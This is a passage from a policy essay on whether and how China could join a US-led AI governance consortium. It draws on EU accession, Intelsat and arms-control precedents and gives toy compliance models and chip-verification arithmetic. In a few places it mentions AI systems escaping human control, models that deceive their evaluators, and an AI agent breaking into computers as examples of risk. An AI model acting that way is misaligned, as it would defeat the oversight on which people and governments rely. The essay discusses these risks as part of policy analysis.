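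McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues that China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China's economy. This suggests that a broad coalition would have considerable leverage. But he also expects poorer countries to resist taking sides if Chinese companies offer cheaper technology or pay for roads and airports. A ban by nine countries would then leave China much of the world to sell to.

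The severity of the ban would also depend on what counted as AI-related trade. China could probably bear a ban on only models and data centres, but a ban on any product that AI had helped to design might eventually cover most manufactured goods. That would also hurt the members heavily, since they buy so much from China, so the Chinese government could doubt that they would impose it.

### Safety knowledge and limits on American AI

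An AI consortium would gain little by withholding safety knowledge from China. Companies already publish many of their safety methods, and Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's. The members would also suffer if a Chinese system escaped control because its developers lacked a method that others already had, so they would have good reason to share most of what they knew even if China did not meet their conditions. Some details would still be sensitive, especially those that reveal how a model works or how to attack it.

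China cannot limit American AI by itself. Forethought expects that if governments came to believe AGI was near, they would fear total disempowerment by whichever country built it first. A Chinese government with that fear could value American restraint far more than chips or markets. A commitment to such restraint may be the closest thing a consortium has to the WTO's promise of secure trade.

Forethought's project would offer only part of it. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, but they would also try to move further ahead. China would have to give up its own frontier training and rely on a promise from a body in which the United States held most of the votes. China has some reason to doubt such a promise, because the United States imposed tariffs on it after it joined the WTO.

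Amodei's speed limit would bind both countries, so it comes closer to what China might want. But it would give China a reason to make concessions only if China believes it can't get American restraint without them. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for American companies to slow down, and China would benefit from a slowdown those companies adopted for their own reasons.

Analysts disagree about how much the members need China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. ChinaTalk suggests that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, partly because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

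If Lifland is right, leaving China outside could be disastrous for the members, so the Chinese government might expect them to admit it on easy terms. If ChinaTalk is right, the members could wait, as WTO members did. But both could be right, because ChinaTalk considers fairly limited slowdowns, such as holding models back for an extra six months, while Lifland argues that a delay of many years needs Chinese agreement.

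### What China can withhold

China also controls supplies that the members need, above all rare earths. Manufacturers use these metals in strong magnets for missiles, drones, electric cars and other products. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refined about 90 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024. When China began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks.

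In the truce later that year, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths in return for lower American tariffs. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that this suspension was due to expire in late November. Just before the leaders met that month, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rule.

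Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, says the United States must "tread carefully" because China now has sharper tools for retaliation. He adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A consortium that cut China off from AI trade might therefore find it harder to build its own computing capacity. Founders such as Japan, Germany and South Korea would also suffer, because their car and electronics companies use large quantities of magnets.

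Rare earths give China a good defence against exclusion, but they are less useful for gaining entry on its own terms. The members could respond by developing other sources, as China is doing with chips. They may succeed sooner than China, because the chemistry of refining rare earths is much better known than the manufacture of the most advanced chips. Developing these sources would still take years. For example, the American company MP Materials announced a large new magnet factory in 2025 that it planned to open in 2028.

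Bringing back rare-earth controls would also harm China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that doing so would destroy the trade truce. She advised China to negotiate instead, because it needed to stop further American restrictions. If she is right, the threat of controls restrains the United States mainly as long as China does not carry it out.

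Neither country therefore depends on the other one-sidedly, as the eastern applicants depended on the European Union. Each can hurt the other quickly, and each expects to be less exposed in a few years. This gives each government a reason to delay a permanent agreement if it thinks its bargaining position will improve.

### Rival clubs

China could lead a club of its own instead of joining one. Supporters of an American-led project can point to Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought based its plan. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. By 1969, Intelsat's satellites covered the globe.

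The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained tiny, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. If an AI consortium went the same way, China might end up with a few dependent partners while most countries joined the American-led project.

China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. The United States had a large lead in communications satellites, whereas Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones and have customers in many countries. A telephone network also becomes more useful as more people connect to it, so a newcomer had good reason to choose the larger one, but a company can use a cheap Chinese AI model for routine work and an American one for harder problems.

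The Soviet comparison still fits in one respect, because a Chinese-led club could not offer its members nearly as much computing power as an American-led one. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips themselves. The shortage matters more to a country that hopes to train its own model than to one that needs a cheap model for its schools.

AI in 2026 is more like Intelsat's later years than its first decade. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and from regional ones in the 1980s. Its founders had also agreed to renegotiate their original terms, and from 1973 the United States could cast no more than 40 per cent of the vote.

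China joined Intelsat in 1977, under these revised terms. It had no part in founding the organisation, so its entry is slight evidence that China will join an American-founded technical body once the United States no longer has a majority. But joining required little of China at home, and it had no comparable system to give up, whereas an AI consortium would ask it to stop developing its most important technology independently.

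European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. Many middle-sized countries might do the same in AI, but China already has the technology to compete.

China founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after its premier, Li Qiang, proposed it at a conference in Shanghai. How far the organisation improves China's outside option depends on what it gives its members. If it only holds meetings and drafts standards, it may raise China's standing, but it won't replace any chips or foreign customers. If it provides poorer countries with data centres and models, it could create markets for China that an American-led group would find hard to close.

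A Chinese-led group would look like a real rival if its members adopted Chinese systems for important public services or refused to apply a consortium's trade ban. The number of members would be a poor guide to its importance, because a government can join without giving up much and still buy American chips, and many would probably prefer to belong to both groups.

### What the two governments say

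Chinese state media reacted to Amodei's September essay with suspicion. China Daily, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, said the coordination the American companies proposed resembled "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". In its view, the companies wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested.

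Another state newspaper, the Global Times, accused the plan's supporters of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). These objections concern both chips and who writes the rules, so they fit the view that great powers want to join as equals. But a newspaper article doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and China accepted rules written by others when it joined the WTO.

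China Daily called on China and the United States to work together where neither could manage the consequences alone, and welcomed their planned dialogue on AI safety. Chinese regulators have also said that AI needs monitoring because it might go beyond human control. There may therefore be some demand in China for common limits, even if its government has no interest in joining an American-led project.

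The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments take part as equals, and neither has to change its laws to attend.

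President Trump has opposed slowing American AI development. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he sees AI as a race with one winner, he has little reason to offer China, his main rival, a share in the leading project.

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times, but the summit produced no major breakthrough. Trump seemed to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which the United States would keep from China, and less advanced ones, which American companies could still sell.

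An American offer of better chips might not last. Trump has two years left in office, and a new Congress takes its seats in January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling they would press for stricter controls on advanced chips. China would have to weigh any promise from Trump against the chance that Congress or his successor would withdraw it, possibly after China had given up independent frontier training.

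## Whether entry in stages would work for an AI project

Moravcsik and Vachudova also predicted in 2002 that the balance between the eastern candidates and the EU's members would "change subtly" once the candidates joined. The new members would have votes, and together they could block some ordinary laws as well as decisions that needed unanimity. They had learned from the capped subsidies and long transition periods that only tough bargaining got results, so they would probably use their votes to demand more money. Moravcsik and Vachudova did not expect them to bring disruptive policies into the Union.

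In Poland, the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, packed the constitutional court and later set up a chamber that could punish judges. Suspending Poland's voting rights required the agreement of all the other members, and Hungary said it would refuse. The Commission had somewhat more success by holding back tens of billions of euros. Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber in 2022, but it received most of the money only after a new government took office.

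The members could not take back Poland's membership, but they could withhold its funds. Staged accession would let them withdraw more of the reward. Lehne and colleagues describe proposals that would let candidates into some EU programmes and funds before entry, and limit new members' say in decisions for an initial period. If a country stopped respecting EU standards, the Union could exclude it from the programmes again. The Commission is less sure about this, because a country that takes part in EU policies might acquire rights enforceable in court.

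For Montenegro, entry in stages would mainly make a long wait more bearable. With a peer such as China, the members would also want stages because they would need some way to hold it to its commitments after its first steps into an AI consortium. China might gain so much from those steps that it no longer needed the rest.

### When a half-admitted country keeps its word

Let F be the value of the benefits still to come, R the value of benefits the country already has but the members can withdraw, and C the cost of continuing to comply. A country that breaks its commitments saves C but loses F and R. It will therefore keep them while

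F + R > C.

Benefits that the members have handed over for good don't appear here, because the country keeps them whatever it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 4 and F is 2. If the country also has a benefit worth 3 that the members can withdraw, it complies, since 2 + 3 is more than 4. If the members have given it that benefit permanently, only F is left, and the country doesn't comply, since 2 is less than 4.

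The difference grows as entry proceeds. Suppose now that the members hand over benefits worth 9 in three equal instalments, and C stays at 4:

| Point reached | F + R if the members can withdraw everything | F + R if they can withdraw nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first instalment | 9 | 9 |
| After the first | 9 | 6 |
| After the second | 9 | 3 |
| After the third | 9 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the country stops complying after the second instalment. Members who expect this have a reason to withhold that instalment, so the arrangement could collapse earlier. Dividing a permanent reward into stages delays the members' loss of leverage but does not prevent it.

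### What the members could take back

The possible benefits of an AI consortium differ a great deal in this respect:

| Benefit | Could the members withdraw it? | What the country would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Yes, at some risk to themselves | Details of past incidents |
| Shared test methods | Only new ones | The methods it has learned |
| Paid access to models | Yes, at once | Whatever it learned from their outputs |
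| Computing time in members' data centres | Yes, at once | Any trained model it had copied out |
| Equity | Yes, if the treaty allowed it | Profits already paid |
| Votes | On paper | The results of past decisions |
| Technical know-how | No | All of it, until it goes out of date |
| Model weights | No | A working copy of the model |

Computing time is probably the most useful of these for the members, because the chips stay in their buildings. Selling chips gives them less control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the United States has allowed some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200. The United States can refuse further licences, but it can't recover chips already delivered.

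Members can close a customer's account just as quickly, but the customer may already have copied some of the model's capabilities through distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models in this way. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, members can only partly withdraw the benefits of paid access.

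Incident warnings have the opposite problem. A government can easily stop sending them, and China did something similar in August 2022, when it suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, though they used it little after that, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. But if a consortium stopped warning China about an escaped AI system, the system would be harder to contain, and China would presumably stop sending warnings in return. Carrying out the threat would hurt the members about as much as China, so the threat isn't very believable.

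An equity stake works as leverage only if governments have the legal power to freeze it and are willing to use that power. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, so they can withhold a large state's property. China has certainly noticed this, and would value a stake in an American-led project at less than its face amount. The harder the treaty made it to freeze the stake, the less useful the stake would be as leverage.

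Votes are a problem because a member can use them to protect everything else it has received. The EU bars a government from voting on whether to suspend its own rights, but Hungary could vote to protect Poland. A consortium could give China votes on budgets and research plans and exclude it from votes on its own compliance, but another member could still vote to protect it.

Know-how and weights look like the worst things to give away, but they go out of date. A country with last year's model will still want this year's, so members can keep some leverage by steadily supplying new models. This stops working once a model is good enough at AI research to help its owner build the next one. China would want the weights most at that stage, so members would have to be especially careful with them then.

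### Substitutes

R is worth only as much as the country would lose without it. If Chinese chips could do most of what China rents from the members, R might fall from 3 to 1. F + R would then be 3, which is less than the cost of 4, and China would stop complying even though the members had done nothing wrong. The benefits could speed this up, because a Chinese company that pays to use a leading model for its engineering gets better at building its own models, which weakens the next threat to cut it off.

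A strict condition could slow or reverse this process. If China really gave up independent frontier training, as Forethought's plan requires, its own models would fall further behind every month, and access to the members' models would become more valuable to it. R would grow after entry, and so would the members' leverage. But the Chinese government can foresee this. It would have to agree, while it still had a good alternative, to become steadily more dependent on a group led by its main rival. That kind of dependence is what made the eastern applicants so easy to influence.

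For that reason, a peer is least likely to accept the condition that would best preserve the members' leverage. A milder condition, such as testing models before release, would be easier to accept but would leave China free to build its substitutes.

### Years of accession, months of AI progress

According to Lehne and colleagues, countries used to take about a decade on average to join the EU after applying, and have taken longer this century. The acquis, the body of EU law that applicants must adopt, changes during those years, but a food-safety inspectorate set up in the third year is still useful in the tenth.

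Access to an AI model may lose its value before China has earned it. If the members offered access to their best current model and took a year to decide whether China qualified, Chinese companies, which trail by about seven months, would probably have matched the model by then. To keep the reward valuable, members would have to promise access to whatever model was best when China qualified. That would commit them to sharing systems whose abilities and dangers nobody yet knew.

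Conditions also go out of date. A fixed limit on the computing power used in training becomes looser over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its proposed limits have this problem and allows for changing them later.

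Diplomacy has been slow even on much easier subjects, such as an AI incident channel that involves no inspections and gives neither country any technology. Trump and Xi agreed in principle in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, but they agreed on the channel only in late September. In early October CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, quoted the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd as saying he understood the channel was already running. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

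A consortium could save time by agreeing on the later stages in advance, so that a test result triggered the next step without a new negotiation. In the EU, by contrast, any member can veto nearly every step. But automatic steps would require the consortium's members to give up their vetoes over a rival, and EU members have been reluctant to give up theirs even over a country as small as North Macedonia.

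### What each stage would have to check

Withdrawing a benefit is useful only if the members find out that China has broken its commitments. What they would need to know changes from one stage to the next:

| Benefit offered | What the members would have to check |
|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Whether companies tell their government about serious incidents, and whether it passes them on |
| Shared test methods | Whether companies test the models they actually use |
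| Paid access to models | Whether customers are training rival models on the outputs |
| Computing time | What is running in the members' own data centres |
| Equity, votes or model weights | Whether China is training a frontier model anywhere else |

The members can inspect their own data centres whenever they like, but Chinese companies' testing is harder to observe. Chinese regulators may examine training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. China's latest safety framework calls for developers to check safety during training and lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks, but it is only guidance. American rules do not give evaluators a right to stay inside laboratories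 either, though Amodei has proposed one, with checkpoints that apply when a model shows specified dangerous abilities.

The last row is by far the most demanding. Scher and colleagues outline how it could be checked. Intelligence agencies and police would first have to find the existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how each chip was being used. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

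Some arithmetic shows why they might choose a number as small as 16. At best, an H100 does roughly 10^15 useful calculations a second in training, so 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10^16. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. A hidden group of 16 chips would need about two years to reach that limit, whereas 1,600 chips would need about a week. Inspectors can therefore miss a few small groups without much harm, as long as they find any warehouse full of chips.

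Imperfect detection weakens every stage. The country complies only while d × (F + R) > C, where d is the chance that the members notice a violation and respond. In the first example, where F + R was 5 and C was 4, d would have to exceed 0.8. China might also insist on inspecting American data centres to the same standard. The eastern candidates were in no position to ask for that, but it would probably be a peer's first request.

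### Whether an American promise would last

China would have to comply for years in return for benefits that a later American president could cancel. This happened to Iran, which agreed in 2015 to inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 under a new president and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

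Let s be the chance that the members keep their side of the agreement. The country complies only while s × d × (F + R) > C. If s and d are both 0.9, the left side in the same example is 4.05, barely above C. If s falls to 0.8, the left side is 3.6 and the country stops complying. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a little doubt can undo an agreement that looked secure when everyone trusted it.

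AI talks between the two governments have already lapsed once across a change of president. They held a dialogue in May 2024, under Joe Biden, and more than two years later Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, pointed out that there had been no second. Some understandings are so informal that a successor could simply ignore them. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this.

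A treaty would be firmer, but it would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. The other founders could also promise to keep supplying China if the United States left, but they could replace little of what the United States had supplied, since most of the leading models and the companies that design the best chips are American.

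China could best protect itself against changes in American politics by asking for permanent benefits, such as model weights, which no future president can take back once Chinese engineers have copied them. But because the members couldn't withdraw these benefits, they couldn't use them to hold China to its commitments afterwards. Stages can limit how much either side risks at one time, and small early steps may show whether the other side keeps its word, but one side still has to provide something valuable before the other does.

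A compromise might put some of the benefits outside either government's control. China could hold one of the keys to an encrypted model, as the founders would in Forethought's plan, or get its computing time from a data centre in a country that both sides trusted. This would make it harder to cut China off arbitrarily, but also harder to cut it off for a real violation.

### Matched steps by both sides

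One alternative to admitting China by stages is for the American and Chinese governments to take comparable steps, moving to the next only after both have completed the last. Each might, for example, let outside evaluators into one laboratory and then into all the leading ones. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, goes some way towards this. It suggests starting with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns.

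Matched steps don't have to be equal in size. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, which left neither with any missiles of that kind. Each country also sent inspectors to the other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left it after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

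Conditionality is still possible in such an arrangement, but it runs in both directions, because each side benefits from the other's restraint and either can withdraw its own whenever it likes. Restraint has an advantage over computing time or model access as a benefit, because building substitutes does not reduce R. China can learn to make its own chips, but it can't produce American restraint for itself. A threat to resume is also fairly believable, because a government that suspects cheating wants to resume anyway.

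Two countries would struggle to agree on what counts as a matching step when one is ahead. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind American ones. If both countries stop work for six months, China is still seven months behind when work starts again. If both agree to go no further than today's best American model, China reaches that level in about seven months and the American lead is gone. The United States would therefore prefer equal pauses, while China would prefer a common ceiling.

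Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that Trump has said the United States does not want to integrate its AI development with China's and wants to keep its technological advantage. Equal pauses are, in principle, compatible with both aims. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a further problem, which is that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A country with that belief has less reason to agree to a pause that would keep it behind.

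Compared with accession, the members lose the power to demand anything they won't do themselves. The EU could hold candidates to standards on minorities that its own members didn't have to meet. The United States could ask China to admit inspectors only if it admitted some too, and it could hardly make its own restraint depend on Chinese political reform.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

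A November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. MIRI, an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. The ban would be severe by current standards, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model.

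The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states might join it later. As a founding member, China would help write the rules. This would largely remove the loss of rank, S, which is the main obstacle on the status view. It would also mean that accession couldn't be used as leverage over China, because China would already be a member.

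Conditionality would apply mostly to countries other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before others did, so the two would have to bring in the remaining states. They could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and threaten sanctions against states that refused. Their position would be close to the EU's with its eastern candidates, since hardly any country could find an alternative to both of them. Even so, some of these countries have nuclear weapons, and France or India might strongly object to rules that the United States and China had settled between themselves.

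The only strong sanction either leader could impose on the other would be to leave and resume the race. Neither could outvote the other on a council of two, so the agreement might offer no way to settle a dispute over an inspection. If both governments believed the race could kill everyone, each would have a powerful reason to comply but would also hesitate to carry out its threat to resume.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on its industry, and that everyone would forgo the benefits of more capable AI. They add that the political will does not yet exist, and describe a staged route from the present situation to the full agreement. A shared project to build advanced AI would make no sense under their plan, because nobody would be building it.

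The political obstacles are still large a year later. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Chinese government's public position is more favourable. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. But MIRI selected these statements to show that cooperation is possible, and calling for consensus is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

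### Agreements about risk alone

The narrowest option leaves out technology. In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), suggested that the two countries begin by developing a common language for AI risks. CICIR has links to China's Ministry of State Security, so the proposal probably gives some indication of what the government will tolerate, though it isn't official policy. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by the Korean journalist Choi, summarises the proposal from an account in the South China Morning Post.

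Liu wants a minimum system for managing risk that would continue even if competition got worse. The two countries would need to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and at what point a developer should slow down or stop training. They would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters. Liu doubts that anyone can draw fixed red lines while the technology changes so fast, and would adjust the response as the risk changed. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information, since most of their best models are closed.

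Li, a second CICIR researcher, proposes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. Part of this is already under way. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as prompt warnings about serious incidents.

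Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could warn each other about serious AI incidents, they would have to make their own companies report them, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. One trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan, also interviewed by VOA, suggests concentrating on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo expects that whether the warning channel lasts will depend partly on how well it protects sensitive information, because a government will soon stop reporting accidents if its reports reveal its weaknesses.

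Very little conditionality remains at this stage. If one country stops sending warnings, the other can stop too, but it has no large reward to withhold. It needs less leverage, however, because C is small. A government that loses 1 by sending warnings and gains 2 by receiving them will take part even if it expects nothing further. Neither government has to trust the other with its best model, and if a new US president ended the exchange, China would lose some information rather than its AI industry.

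Liu's separation of risk from competition may be hard to maintain. Li counts cutting off a rival's supply chain as harmful competition and says future cooperation depends partly on the United States changing its approach. China could one day make its warnings depend on access to chips, a form of the "reversed conditionality" that Serbia's leaders tried on the EU. The United States could also make access to chips depend on China's warnings.

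The larger loss is that warnings don't limit what either country builds. China and the United States could report every accident promptly and still race to develop systems that neither could control. Liu's question about when to stop training is the exception. If the two governments agreed on an answer and a way to check it, each would know what step it was supposed to match. Without that agreement, China would have no clear way to tell an American pause from a delay an American company chose for its own reasons.
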